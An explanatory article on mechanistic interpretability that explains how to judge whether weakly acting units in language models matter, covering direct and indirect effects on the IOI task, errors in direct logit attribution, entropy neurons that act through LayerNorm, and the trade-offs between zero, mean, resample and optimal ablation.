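# What counts as evidence that a weakly acting internal unit matters

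## How a unit can affect the output directly and indirectly

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how they fit together. Most of this research studies language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of parts, so anyone who wants to explain one behaviour must first decide which parts matter to it, and on what evidence. Here, "unit" means any part, from a single neuron to a whole layer, that a researcher can intervene on separately.

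A common first test measures how strongly each unit pushes the output towards the predicted word. A unit can score close to zero on this test even though the behaviour depends on it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which are units that carry information from one word to another. Five heads, all in the last few layers, had a large direct effect on the output, meaning one that did not pass through other heads. Four heads in slightly earlier layers did not. The researchers then replaced the output of those four with what the same heads produce on sentences where the two people trade roles. The model had scored the right name 3.55 higher than the wrong one, but after the change it scored the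 wrong name 3.16 higher.

Those four heads affect the output indirectly, by changing what later heads do. The usual test misses this effect.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers only ever add. The final state $r$ of the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum, apart from some constant terms:

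$$r = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector and $c_i$ is whatever unit $i$ wrote. A vector that layer 2 writes is still there at layer 12 unless some later unit writes its negative. So a unit can influence the output, or any later unit, with nothing in between. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, direct effects in such a model may skip many layers.

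GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and a block of 3,072 neurons. A head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight each position gets. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. An earlier unit can change a later head's queries or keys, which determine the positions it copies from, or its values, which determine what it copies. If the unit changes the query, the later head may copy "John" where it would have copied "Mary", even though the unit wrote nothing that resembles either name. The four heads in the example above work mainly in this way.

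Neurons are simpler. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes each one by the two vectors it owns, a read row $w$ and a write column $c$. The neuron takes the dot product of $w$ with the incoming stream $z$, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds the resulting multiple of $c$ to the stream:

$$a(z) = \phi(w \cdot z), \qquad \text{write} = a(z)\,c.$$

The direction of the write never changes, only its size and sometimes its sign.

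Before any head or neuron reads the stream, the model normalises it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

with $\mu$ the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned constants that the model applies entry by entry. Many other models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean. Subtracting the mean and applying the constants cause an analyst no trouble, because they are linear and can merge into the neighbouring layers. Dividing by $\sigma$ does cause trouble. A unit that writes a large vector raises $\sigma$, and so shrinks everything that every other unit has written, as seen by whatever reads the stream next.

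At the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one logit per token, the model's raw score for that token as the next one. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

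Some units affect these scores directly. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that advance a sequence by one step. They took the representation of "Monday" after the first block of neurons, multiplied it by the head's combined value and output matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether "Tuesday" scored above every other day. In models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, they found heads that passed this kind of test for more than half of the numbers, days, months and letters tried. Examining such a unit's direct effect on the output is a good way to learn what it does.

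### The IOI task

Wang and colleagues named the completion in the Mary and John example indirect object identification, or IOI. It can be solved simply by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Their test sentences came from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every inserted word is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences.

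They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Under softmax, the logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The metric is designed to exclude those other words and isolate the choice between the two names. A unit that raises the logits of all names equally, because a name belongs there, therefore contributes nothing to it.

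Testing what a unit does with the names requires a comparison sentence that lacks the relevant information but is otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and called the result the ABC distribution. These sentences are still grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so no single answer is right. The IOI sentence is the clean prompt, and its ABC partner is the corrupted prompt. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have been a poorer baseline because they all repeat a name, and the average would preserve that information.

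*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies the task to GPT-2, the model it began with, and to models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other units come from the statistics of cause and effect. The standard reference is *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001. One of its examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference it makes when patients take aspirin as they please. The direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the difference that the change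 in aspirin makes when patients go without the drug but take the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

In symbols, let a cause $X$ move from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, let $Z$ stand for everything between the cause and the outcome, and let $Y$ be the outcome. Then

$$\text{total} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

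The expression $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ is the outcome when the cause has its new value but everything between the cause and the outcome keeps the values it had under the old one. This quantity is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A researcher can easily measure it in a neural network by running the same prompt repeatedly and holding any activation at any value.

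McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply the definitions to transformers by treating the network's computational graph as the causal graph. The cause is a unit's activation, and the outcome is a logit or a logit difference. To measure the total effect, one changes the activation and recomputes everything after it. To measure the direct effect, one changes the activation but holds every later unit at its original activation, so the change reaches the output only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the effect through all other paths.

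A unit's direct and indirect effects can differ greatly. Suppose that in a toy network, unit $U$ copies the input, unit $V$ copies $U$, and the output is $0.1U + 3V$. Let the input go from 0 to 1. If $V$ is held at 0 while $U$ changes, the output rises by 0.1, which is $U$'s direct effect. If the $0.1U$ term is held at 0 while $V$ changes as it normally would, the output rises by 3, which is $U$'s indirect effect. When both change, the output rises by 3.1. $V$'s direct effect is thirty times $U$'s, but deleting $U$ reduces the output to 0, while deleting $V$ reduces it only to 0.1.

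Here the direct and indirect parts add up to the total, as Pearl shows they must in any linear system. Transformers are not linear. Change the toy output to the product $U \times V$ and the sum fails completely: moving $U$ alone gives 0, moving $V$ alone gives 0, and moving both gives 1. Pearl describes a patient much like this, who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the treatment works only alongside aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on that patient. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is zero too, and still the patient recovers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues account for the missing amount with a third term, the interaction, so that the total is the direct part plus the indirect part plus the interaction:

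$$\text{interaction} = Y_{x,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} + Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x^*}}.$$

In the product example, it equals 1, which is the whole effect. Products of this kind occur throughout a transformer, because each attention head multiplies weights that depend on some units by values that depend on others.

"Direct" always means direct relative to a list of possible intermediaries, and that list can differ between papers. Wang and colleagues counted a path as direct if it avoided other attention heads, even when it ran through blocks of neurons. Under the stricter definition, which also counts neurons as intermediaries, part of what they measured is indirect.

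A second difference, which is more likely to cause confusion, is that Vaidyanathan and colleagues, like much of the literature on patching, treat the *prompt* as the cause and the unit as the intermediary. Their "indirect effect" is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the unit, whatever route it takes afterwards, and it corresponds to the unit's total effect in the definitions above. The adjectives also vary. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined the "pure" direct effect in 1992 and that Pearl renamed it "natural". Vaidyanathan and colleagues call Pearl's indirect effect "pure" and use "natural" for a version that includes the interaction.

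### Direct logit attribution

Of the three effects, researchers measure the direct one most often, because it costs almost nothing. The final stream is a sum of writes. If the last normalisation were linear too, the logit difference would split into one term per unit, and a single run of the model would supply all of them. Direct logit attribution makes the normalisation linear by decree. It takes the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run, freezes it, and multiplies each unit's write by the unembedding. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, the score of a unit that wrote $c$ is

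$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \left(\frac{c - \bar{c}}{\sigma(r)} \odot \gamma\right)\cdot\left(W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]\right),$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean of $c$'s entries. The method remains in everyday use: *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies it, on the stated ground that a fixed scale makes contributions additive.

But $\sigma$ is not really fixed, since the unit helped to set it. Baroni and colleagues compare the frozen score with the result of an honest subtraction, in which one takes the unit's write out of the final stream and normalises again:

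$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\cdot W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\cdot W_U.$$

A line of algebra shows what the frozen score leaves out. Write $v$ for the direction in the stream that favours the token in question, with $\gamma$ and the mean subtraction folded in. Then

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - \mathrm{DLA}(c) = (r-c)\cdot v\,\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

The error in a unit's attribution score is the other units' total contribution before scaling, multiplied by the change this unit causes in $1/\sigma$. Suppose the other units contribute 10 before scaling, and this unit writes nothing along $v$ but raises $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.25. Its attribution score is zero, even though it lowers the logit from 10 to 8.

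Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens each, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between the two quantities was 49% of the average size of the exact one, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then removed LayerNorm from the model by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning the model to recover. This reduced the error to 0%. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning that kept its LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so the extra training did not remove the error. The 0% was expected, because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant, so the informative result is the large error in the original model.

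How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), compared scores of this type with direct effects measured by intervention, on a task where GPT-2 small must continue a span of years with a later year. The summed results differed only in magnitude, and they judged that worries about the method were "not dire". *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) suggests that this is because the final rescaling is about the same for every head at any one prediction, so it distorts the sizes of the scores but not their ranking. Both findings are compatible with an average error of 49%, which is an error in size. This reassurance applies to units that write mostly towards particular words, but not to a unit that acts mainly by changing $\sigma$, because the frozen score omits that effect.

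The papers also disagree about whether the rescaling is part of a unit's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues freeze the scale when they measure the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues recompute it. Counting the rescaling as an indirect influence is more useful because it distinguishes a unit that acts by shrinking the other contributions from a unit that promotes a word.

Even an exact measure of a unit's direct effect would leave out its effects through later units, which are the larger part of the problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks the omissions by how badly they affect heads in early layers. The mildest is the final rescaling. A more serious omission is that later heads may amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, which can make the early head's score too small or give it the wrong sign. The most serious is that a head's output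 may point towards the answer only after a later block of neurons has transformed it, in which case no linear reading of the stream at the head's own layer can detect the head.

A unit can also seem more important than it is if only its direct effect is measured. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six heads in a later layer erase about 91% of one first-layer head's output by reading it and writing it back with the sign reversed. On prompts such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". Its score hardly changed when they fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The head did affect the output directly, but its indirect effect through the later heads largely cancelled this. Pearl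 gives a medical example of such opposing effects, in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis directly while preventing it indirectly by preventing pregnancies. Janiak and colleagues examined only one head closely, in a very small model. They recommend checking attribution scores against activation patching, which captures both direct and indirect effects.

The mismatch also occurs outside toy models. McGrath and colleagues computed direct and total effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers, and for most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a layer eliminates its direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of input they depend on. The researchers traced the difference to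 later layers, whose outputs changed in ways that counteracted the removal.

### What a weak score can mean

A unit that looks weak from the output may be in any of several quite different situations.

- It may feed later units. The four heads in the IOI example belong here, as does $U$ in the toy network.
- It may act through normalisation, changing the scale of the whole stream while writing little that favours one word over another.
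- It may be a backup. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that write the correct name most strongly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over a job they had barely been doing.
- It may be in opposition to another unit. Two of the five heads with large direct effects on the IOI task push *against* the correct name, and one of these shares a layer with a head that pushes for it. Anyone who scored that layer as a whole would see the two partly cancel. Such cancellation is common: across eighteen models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.
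- It may be one of many small contributors. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single block of neurons after the first and the model still did the IOI task well. With all of those blocks gone, it could not do the task at all.
- Or it may be irrelevant.

Removing the unit distinguishes some of these cases but not all. If the unit acts through later units or through normalisation, removing it should noticeably change the behaviour. Removing an opposing unit should make the behaviour stronger. But removing a backup, one of hundreds of small contributors, or a unit with no role in the task can change almost nothing. It remains to establish which observations would separate these last three cases, and how much each observation would justify a researcher in claiming.

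## Neurons that act through normalisation

Removing a unit can show that it matters without showing how it acts. If a researcher suspects that it acts through normalisation, this is unusually easy to test, because the effect would pass through a single number, the standard deviation $\sigma$ by which the model divides the final residual stream. The researcher can hold $\sigma$ fixed or retrain the model to run without it. Researchers have done both for entropy neurons, a handful of neurons in the last layer of many language models. They are named after the quantity they change. Entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and largest when every token is equally likely.

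### A large neuron that barely moves the logits

GPT-2 models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that ends training with large weights presumably improves the predictions by enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in a model of the GPT-2 medium design. Most simply responded to the start of a text. The neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights was in the last layer, and when they multiplied its write column by the unembedding, the result varied less across the vocabulary than for any other neuron in the model. This neuron added almost the same amount to every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. It also had no later units to influence, so direct logit attribution would suggest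 it was useless.

They guessed that the neuron worked through LayerNorm, and tested this by forcing its activation to a series of fixed values. As the value rose, $\sigma$ and the entropy of the prediction rose steeply, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. They used twenty random neurons from the last two layers as a comparison. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. They cautioned that forcing an activation shows what a neuron can do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation lowered the entropy.

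### How a change of scale changes confidence

Suppose two words score 6 and 3 before normalisation, and $\sigma$ is 3. The logits are 2 and 1, and the first word has probability 0.73. A neuron then writes a large vector that leaves both scores unchanged but raises $\sigma$ to 6. The logits become 1 and 0.5, and the first word's probability falls to 0.62. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.66.

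This also explains why such a neuron would need large weights. If its write is uncorrelated with the rest of the stream, the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \sigma^2 + s^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the write's own entries. To raise $\sigma$ from 3 to 6, the neuron must write a vector with $s \approx 5.2$, which is larger than everything else in the stream put together. A write one tenth the size of the stream would raise $\sigma$ by only half a percent. The requirement loosens if the stream already has a component along the neuron's direction, because a covariance term then enters the sum and a modest write has a bigger effect. That term can also be negative. A neuron that lowers $\sigma$, as the opposite-writing one does, has to work by cancelling something already in the stream.

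### Where these neurons write

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, turned the clue into a procedure. For each last-layer neuron with write column $c$, they computed

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(c) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{W_U[t]\cdot c}{\lVert W_U[t]\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}\right),$$

the variance, over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, of the cosine between the neuron's write column and the token's column of the unembedding. A low value means that the neuron treats all tokens nearly alike. In GPT-2 small they selected six neurons with very low values and large weights.

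A large vector can have so little effect on the 50,257 logits because the unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions. Its singular value decomposition splits the input space into 768 perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix amplifies each one. The factors drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th direction, so the model has in effect a null space of a dozen or so directions. A vector in this space adds to the length of the stream but almost vanishes at the unembedding. All six neurons write almost exclusively in these directions.

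Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the network during training, may partly explain this null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so.

### Holding the scale fixed

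So far this is an argument from weights. The causal test compares two versions of the same ablation. Let $r$ be the final stream, $a$ the neuron's activation and $\bar a$ its average over a body of text. Replacing the activation with its average gives the stream $r' = r + (\bar a - a)\,c$. Write $L(r,\sigma)$ for the model's loss when it divides the stream $r$ by $\sigma$, where loss means minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

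$$\mathrm{TE} = E\,\bigl|L(r',\sigma(r')) - L(r,\sigma(r))\bigr|,$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = E\,\bigl|L(r',\sigma(r)) - L(r,\sigma(r))\bigr|.$$

For the total effect, the model recomputes the normalisation scale after the ablation. For the direct effect, it keeps the scale from the original run. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so any difference between the two effects must be due to the scale.

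Stolfo and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of the six entropy neurons, and of 100 random neurons from the same layer, on 25,600 tokens of web text. Every neuron changes $\sigma$ a little, and the random neurons show how large a gap between the two effects to expect from that alone. For the random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The researchers had picked the six by their weights before measuring any effect, so the prediction could easily have failed.

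They then computed $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ for every last-layer neuron to estimate what fraction of its effect passes through the scale. The neurons that write most into the near-null space also had the highest values. For entropy neurons, the estimate was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect is therefore direct.

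The ratio is not a true share, because both quantities are averages of absolute changes. If the direct route raises the loss by 3 and the scale lowers it by 2, the total effect is 1 and the ratio is −2. Stolfo and colleagues also got negative values when they applied the method to a different intermediary. They were testing neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of words, and they held fixed the component of the logits that tracks word frequency. This increased the effect of some neurons, which means the two routes had opposed each other.

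The method also works for units other than neurons. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) applied it to directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They obtained these directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Ablating one direction that lay largely in the near-null space shifted the entropy far more than ablating random directions did, and the shift shrank substantially when they froze the scale. But other directions in the near-null space had a negligible effect on entropy, so a unit that lies there isn't necessarily an entropy regulator. It may carry some other signal, or nothing the model uses.

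### Removing the normalisation

A weakness of freezing $\sigma$ is that it puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, where the divisor doesn't match the size of the stream. Baroni and colleagues could avoid this because their fine-tuned GPT-2 models run with a constant in place of $\sigma$. If entropy neurons act by changing $\sigma$, they should have no effect in such a model.

In GPT-2 medium, the researchers ranked last-layer neurons by the ratio of weight size to LogitVar. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original model, the model without LayerNorm, and the fine-tuned control that kept its LayerNorm. The researchers then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. This changed the loss for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect on the loss in the model without LayerNorm.

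However, the effect also shrank considerably in the control, which kept LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone weakens these neurons, so someone comparing only the original with the final model would attribute the whole drop to removing LayerNorm. The relevant comparison for LayerNorm is between the control, where some effect remains, and the model without LayerNorm, where none does. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the control's neurons are weaker because fine-tuning slightly reduced the near-null space. That can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned models, since their near-null spaces are almost identical.

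Those two models also differ in another way. To keep training stable, the researchers penalised variation in $\sigma$ from one token position to the next at the final normalisation. The control had no such penalty. Entropy neurons produce this variation, so the penalty could have made their activations steady. Replacing a steady activation with its average has no effect, whatever the neuron's mechanism. Baroni and colleagues describe checks on the neurons' weights, which kept their usual signature, but measuring how much the activations still varied would show whether this happened.

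Even without this complication, the removal experiment was almost certain to show zero effect, because a last-layer neuron has almost no way to affect the output when $\sigma$ is constant and its write is still in the near-null space. The experiment is best read as a check that the account is complete. Freezing $\sigma$ in the original model gives stronger evidence that the neuron acts through the scale, because the weights stay the same.

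Entropy neurons also don't explain every effect of removing LayerNorm. GPT-2 medium became overconfident without it, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues tried to reproduce the change by ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control. The control's entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

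### What accuracy misses

Changing only the scale of the logits does not change which token is most likely. Someone who measured only accuracy, the share of predictions in which the top token is right, would therefore find that an entropy neuron has no effect and conclude that it is irrelevant.

The loss on individual predictions does change, but the changes can cancel in the average. In the two-word example, the rise in $\sigma$ increases the loss from 0.31 to 0.47 when the first word is right, and reduces it from 1.31 to 0.97 when the second is. If the first word is right about 68% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel and the average stays the same, although the loss on every prediction has changed. This is why Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes. The figures from Baroni and colleagues show the same pattern in a real model. Ablating all three neurons in the original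 GPT-2 medium cut the entropy by over 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%.

The logit difference from the IOI task does detect the neuron, because it shrinks when $\sigma$ grows, but the result looks as if the model had become worse at telling Mary from John. A researcher can tell which happened by checking other pairs of words. A change of scale shrinks every logit difference by about the same proportion, whereas a loss of information about the names mainly affects the difference between the names.

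Individual predictions also show what these neurons are for. Stolfo and colleagues took one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and reset its activation to the average whenever it rose higher. This lowered the loss slightly where the model had been right and raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. The neuron works as a hedge, raising the loss slightly on most predictions and lowering it a lot on a few.

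Such a hedge is useful on repeated text, because a model that has seen a passage once tends to predict its continuation with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, suppressing this neuron's extra activation reduced the entropy by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for naturally occurring repeats. When they disabled an upstream attention head that detects repetition, forcing it to look only at the first token, the neuron's activation dropped significantly. This partly answers the doubt that Gurnee and colleagues had raised, since here the neuron responds to ordinary input and its own activation affects the prediction.

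### Direct effects that remain

Because of the link with repetition, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked in *Context Copying Modulation* whether entropy neurons help a model choose between what it has just read and what it learned in training. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model may copy the context ("Italy"), answer from memory ("France"), or say something else. They set the entropy neurons in five models to their average activations and counted how often the type of answer changed, using 100 random sets of neurons as controls.

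Ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating nearly all the random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and more than about nine in ten of them in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppress copying from the context. But the answers changed on only 0.1% to 1% of all prompts, and few of the changes were switches from memory to context. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source became copies of the context, compared with 0.2% under the random ablations. Only 0.5% of the answers from memory did, compared with 0.9% in the controls. Switches from memory to context were more common than in the controls only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. The results are better evidence that the neurons affect copying than that they help settle conflicts between context and memory.

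They also say little about normalisation. The models in this experiment always output their most likely token, so an answer changes only if the ranking does. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which divides the stream by one positive number and adds no constant afterwards, and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which is highest. Whatever changed the answers in that model, it was the neurons' direct effect. (In GPT-2 the argument is less strict, because LayerNorm adds a constant that doesn't shrink with the rest, and a change of scale can tip a close contest.)

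Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, offers a possible explanation of how neurons that barely move the logits could change the top token. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu altered the final stream only within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, holding the scale fixed. These alterations moved the logits less than random ones of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

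This is because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. Suppose a unit raises one token's logit by 1, lowers another's by 1 and leaves the other 50,255 alone. The variance of its effect over the vocabulary is only 0.00004. But if those two tokens were the leading candidates and equally likely, the odds between them are now about 7 to 1. LogitVar counts every token equally, so it can be low even when a unit changes the prediction substantially. Xu found that the leading candidates differ along the least amplified directions far more than random pairs of tokens do. Xu did not test entropy neurons themselves, and the 5% band is wider than the near-null space they write to. Still, a second, direct route of this kind would fit both the changed answers in Llama-3-8B and the large direct effects in Pythia.

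### How far to trust the weights

Large weights are not a dependable sign of these neurons, although they are what led researchers to them. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that the last-layer neurons with low LogitVar and a strong projection onto the near-null space had smaller weights than the rest, so they dropped weight size as a criterion. A neuron with small weights can still affect the scale if its activations are large, or if the stream already has a component along the same direction. The study did not freeze the scale, however, so some of these neurons may have little effect on it.

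Conversely, a neuron's effect can change even when its weights do not. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) investigates why models differ in confidence before and after the further training that makes them follow instructions. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, it selects the ten with the lowest LogitVar. These neurons are largely the same before and after training, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. But when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 medium, the three neurons there also kept their weights, yet their effect disappeared completely. Further training could also change when and how strongly a neuron activates without changing its write column. Ruling that out would require ablating the neurons in both models and comparing the change in entropy.

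## Ablation: what removing a unit shows

Researchers remove a unit by replacing its activation with another value, because the network's computation still requires a value there. The experiments on entropy neurons used the neuron's average activation. Other studies use zero or the activation from a different prompt. The choice affects both the size of the measured effect and what the effect means.

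Let $A(x)$ be the unit's activation on prompt $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when a researcher sets that activation to $a$ and recomputes everything after it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the result as a gap,

$$\Delta = E\,\bigl[L(M_A(X,a),\,M(X))\bigr],$$

where $L$ is a measure of how far the ablated model's prediction is from the normal one, averaged over the prompts $X$. The main kinds of ablation differ only in $a$. Below, $X'$ is another prompt drawn at random from the same dataset.

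| Ablation | Replacement | What a gap of zero would show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | The behaviour survives with the unit switched off |
| Mean | $a = E[A(X')]$ | The behaviour does not need the activation to vary around its average |
| Resample | $a = A(X')$ | The behaviour does not use what the activation carries about the particular prompt |
| Optimal | $a = \arg\min_{a'} E[L(M_A(X,a'),M(X))]$ | Some fixed activation would serve as well as the real ones |

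Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results for the same unit. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains this by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around the average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean-ablating a head that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore changes nothing, but zero-ablating it may have a large effect if later layers depend on that vector.

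*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives evidence that the average matters in practice by comparing the two ablations on units that respond to grammatical agreement. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

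### The argument for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that researchers should choose the replacement by first deciding what "this unit doesn't matter" means. The more sensible meaning is that the activation carries no information relevant to the behaviour. The direct test is to insert the unit's activation from a random other prompt, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks their connection with the right answer. The most literal meaning is that nothing in the model uses the activation at all, which one could test by inserting an enormous number. Researchers can't mean this, because the enormous number would wreck the model in almost every real case. Later units may need the activation to stay in its usual range even if it carries nothing they can use for the task.

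On this view, zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model, one without the unit. Both can insert a value that the unit never takes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and the mean can be just as unusual. For example, a unit that is always at −1 or +1 may have a mean of 0. An unusual value can also push every prediction the same way. If it raises a model's numerical estimates, it will worsen those that were already too high and improve those that were too low, even if the unit carries no relevant information.

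Replacing a unit's activation with a constant also removes variation that the model may rely on. Suppose a second unit takes over whenever the first is inactive. Setting the first unit to zero then activates the backup, and the behaviour is preserved. Resampling replaces the first unit's activation with its value from another input. The unit stays active but carries the wrong information, so the backup stays inactive and the behaviour gets worse.

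### The reply from optimal ablation

Li and Janson agree that the replacement should carry no information about the prompt, but they object that resampling also inserts false information. They distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the activation carried, from spoofing, in which the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in an incoherent state.

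For example, suppose "Mary" is the right answer on half the prompts and "John" on the other half. One unit adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right name, and the rest of the model adds 1. The logit difference is then 3, and the loss, counting only the two names, is 0.05. Setting the unit to its average, which favours neither name, reduces the logit difference to 1 and raises the loss to 0.31. Under resampling, half the replacements favour the right name and half the wrong one, so the logit difference is either 3 or −1. The average logit difference is still 1, but the average loss is 0.68, and the model picks the wrong name half the time. Both ablations delete the same information, so the additional loss under resampling comes from spoofing.

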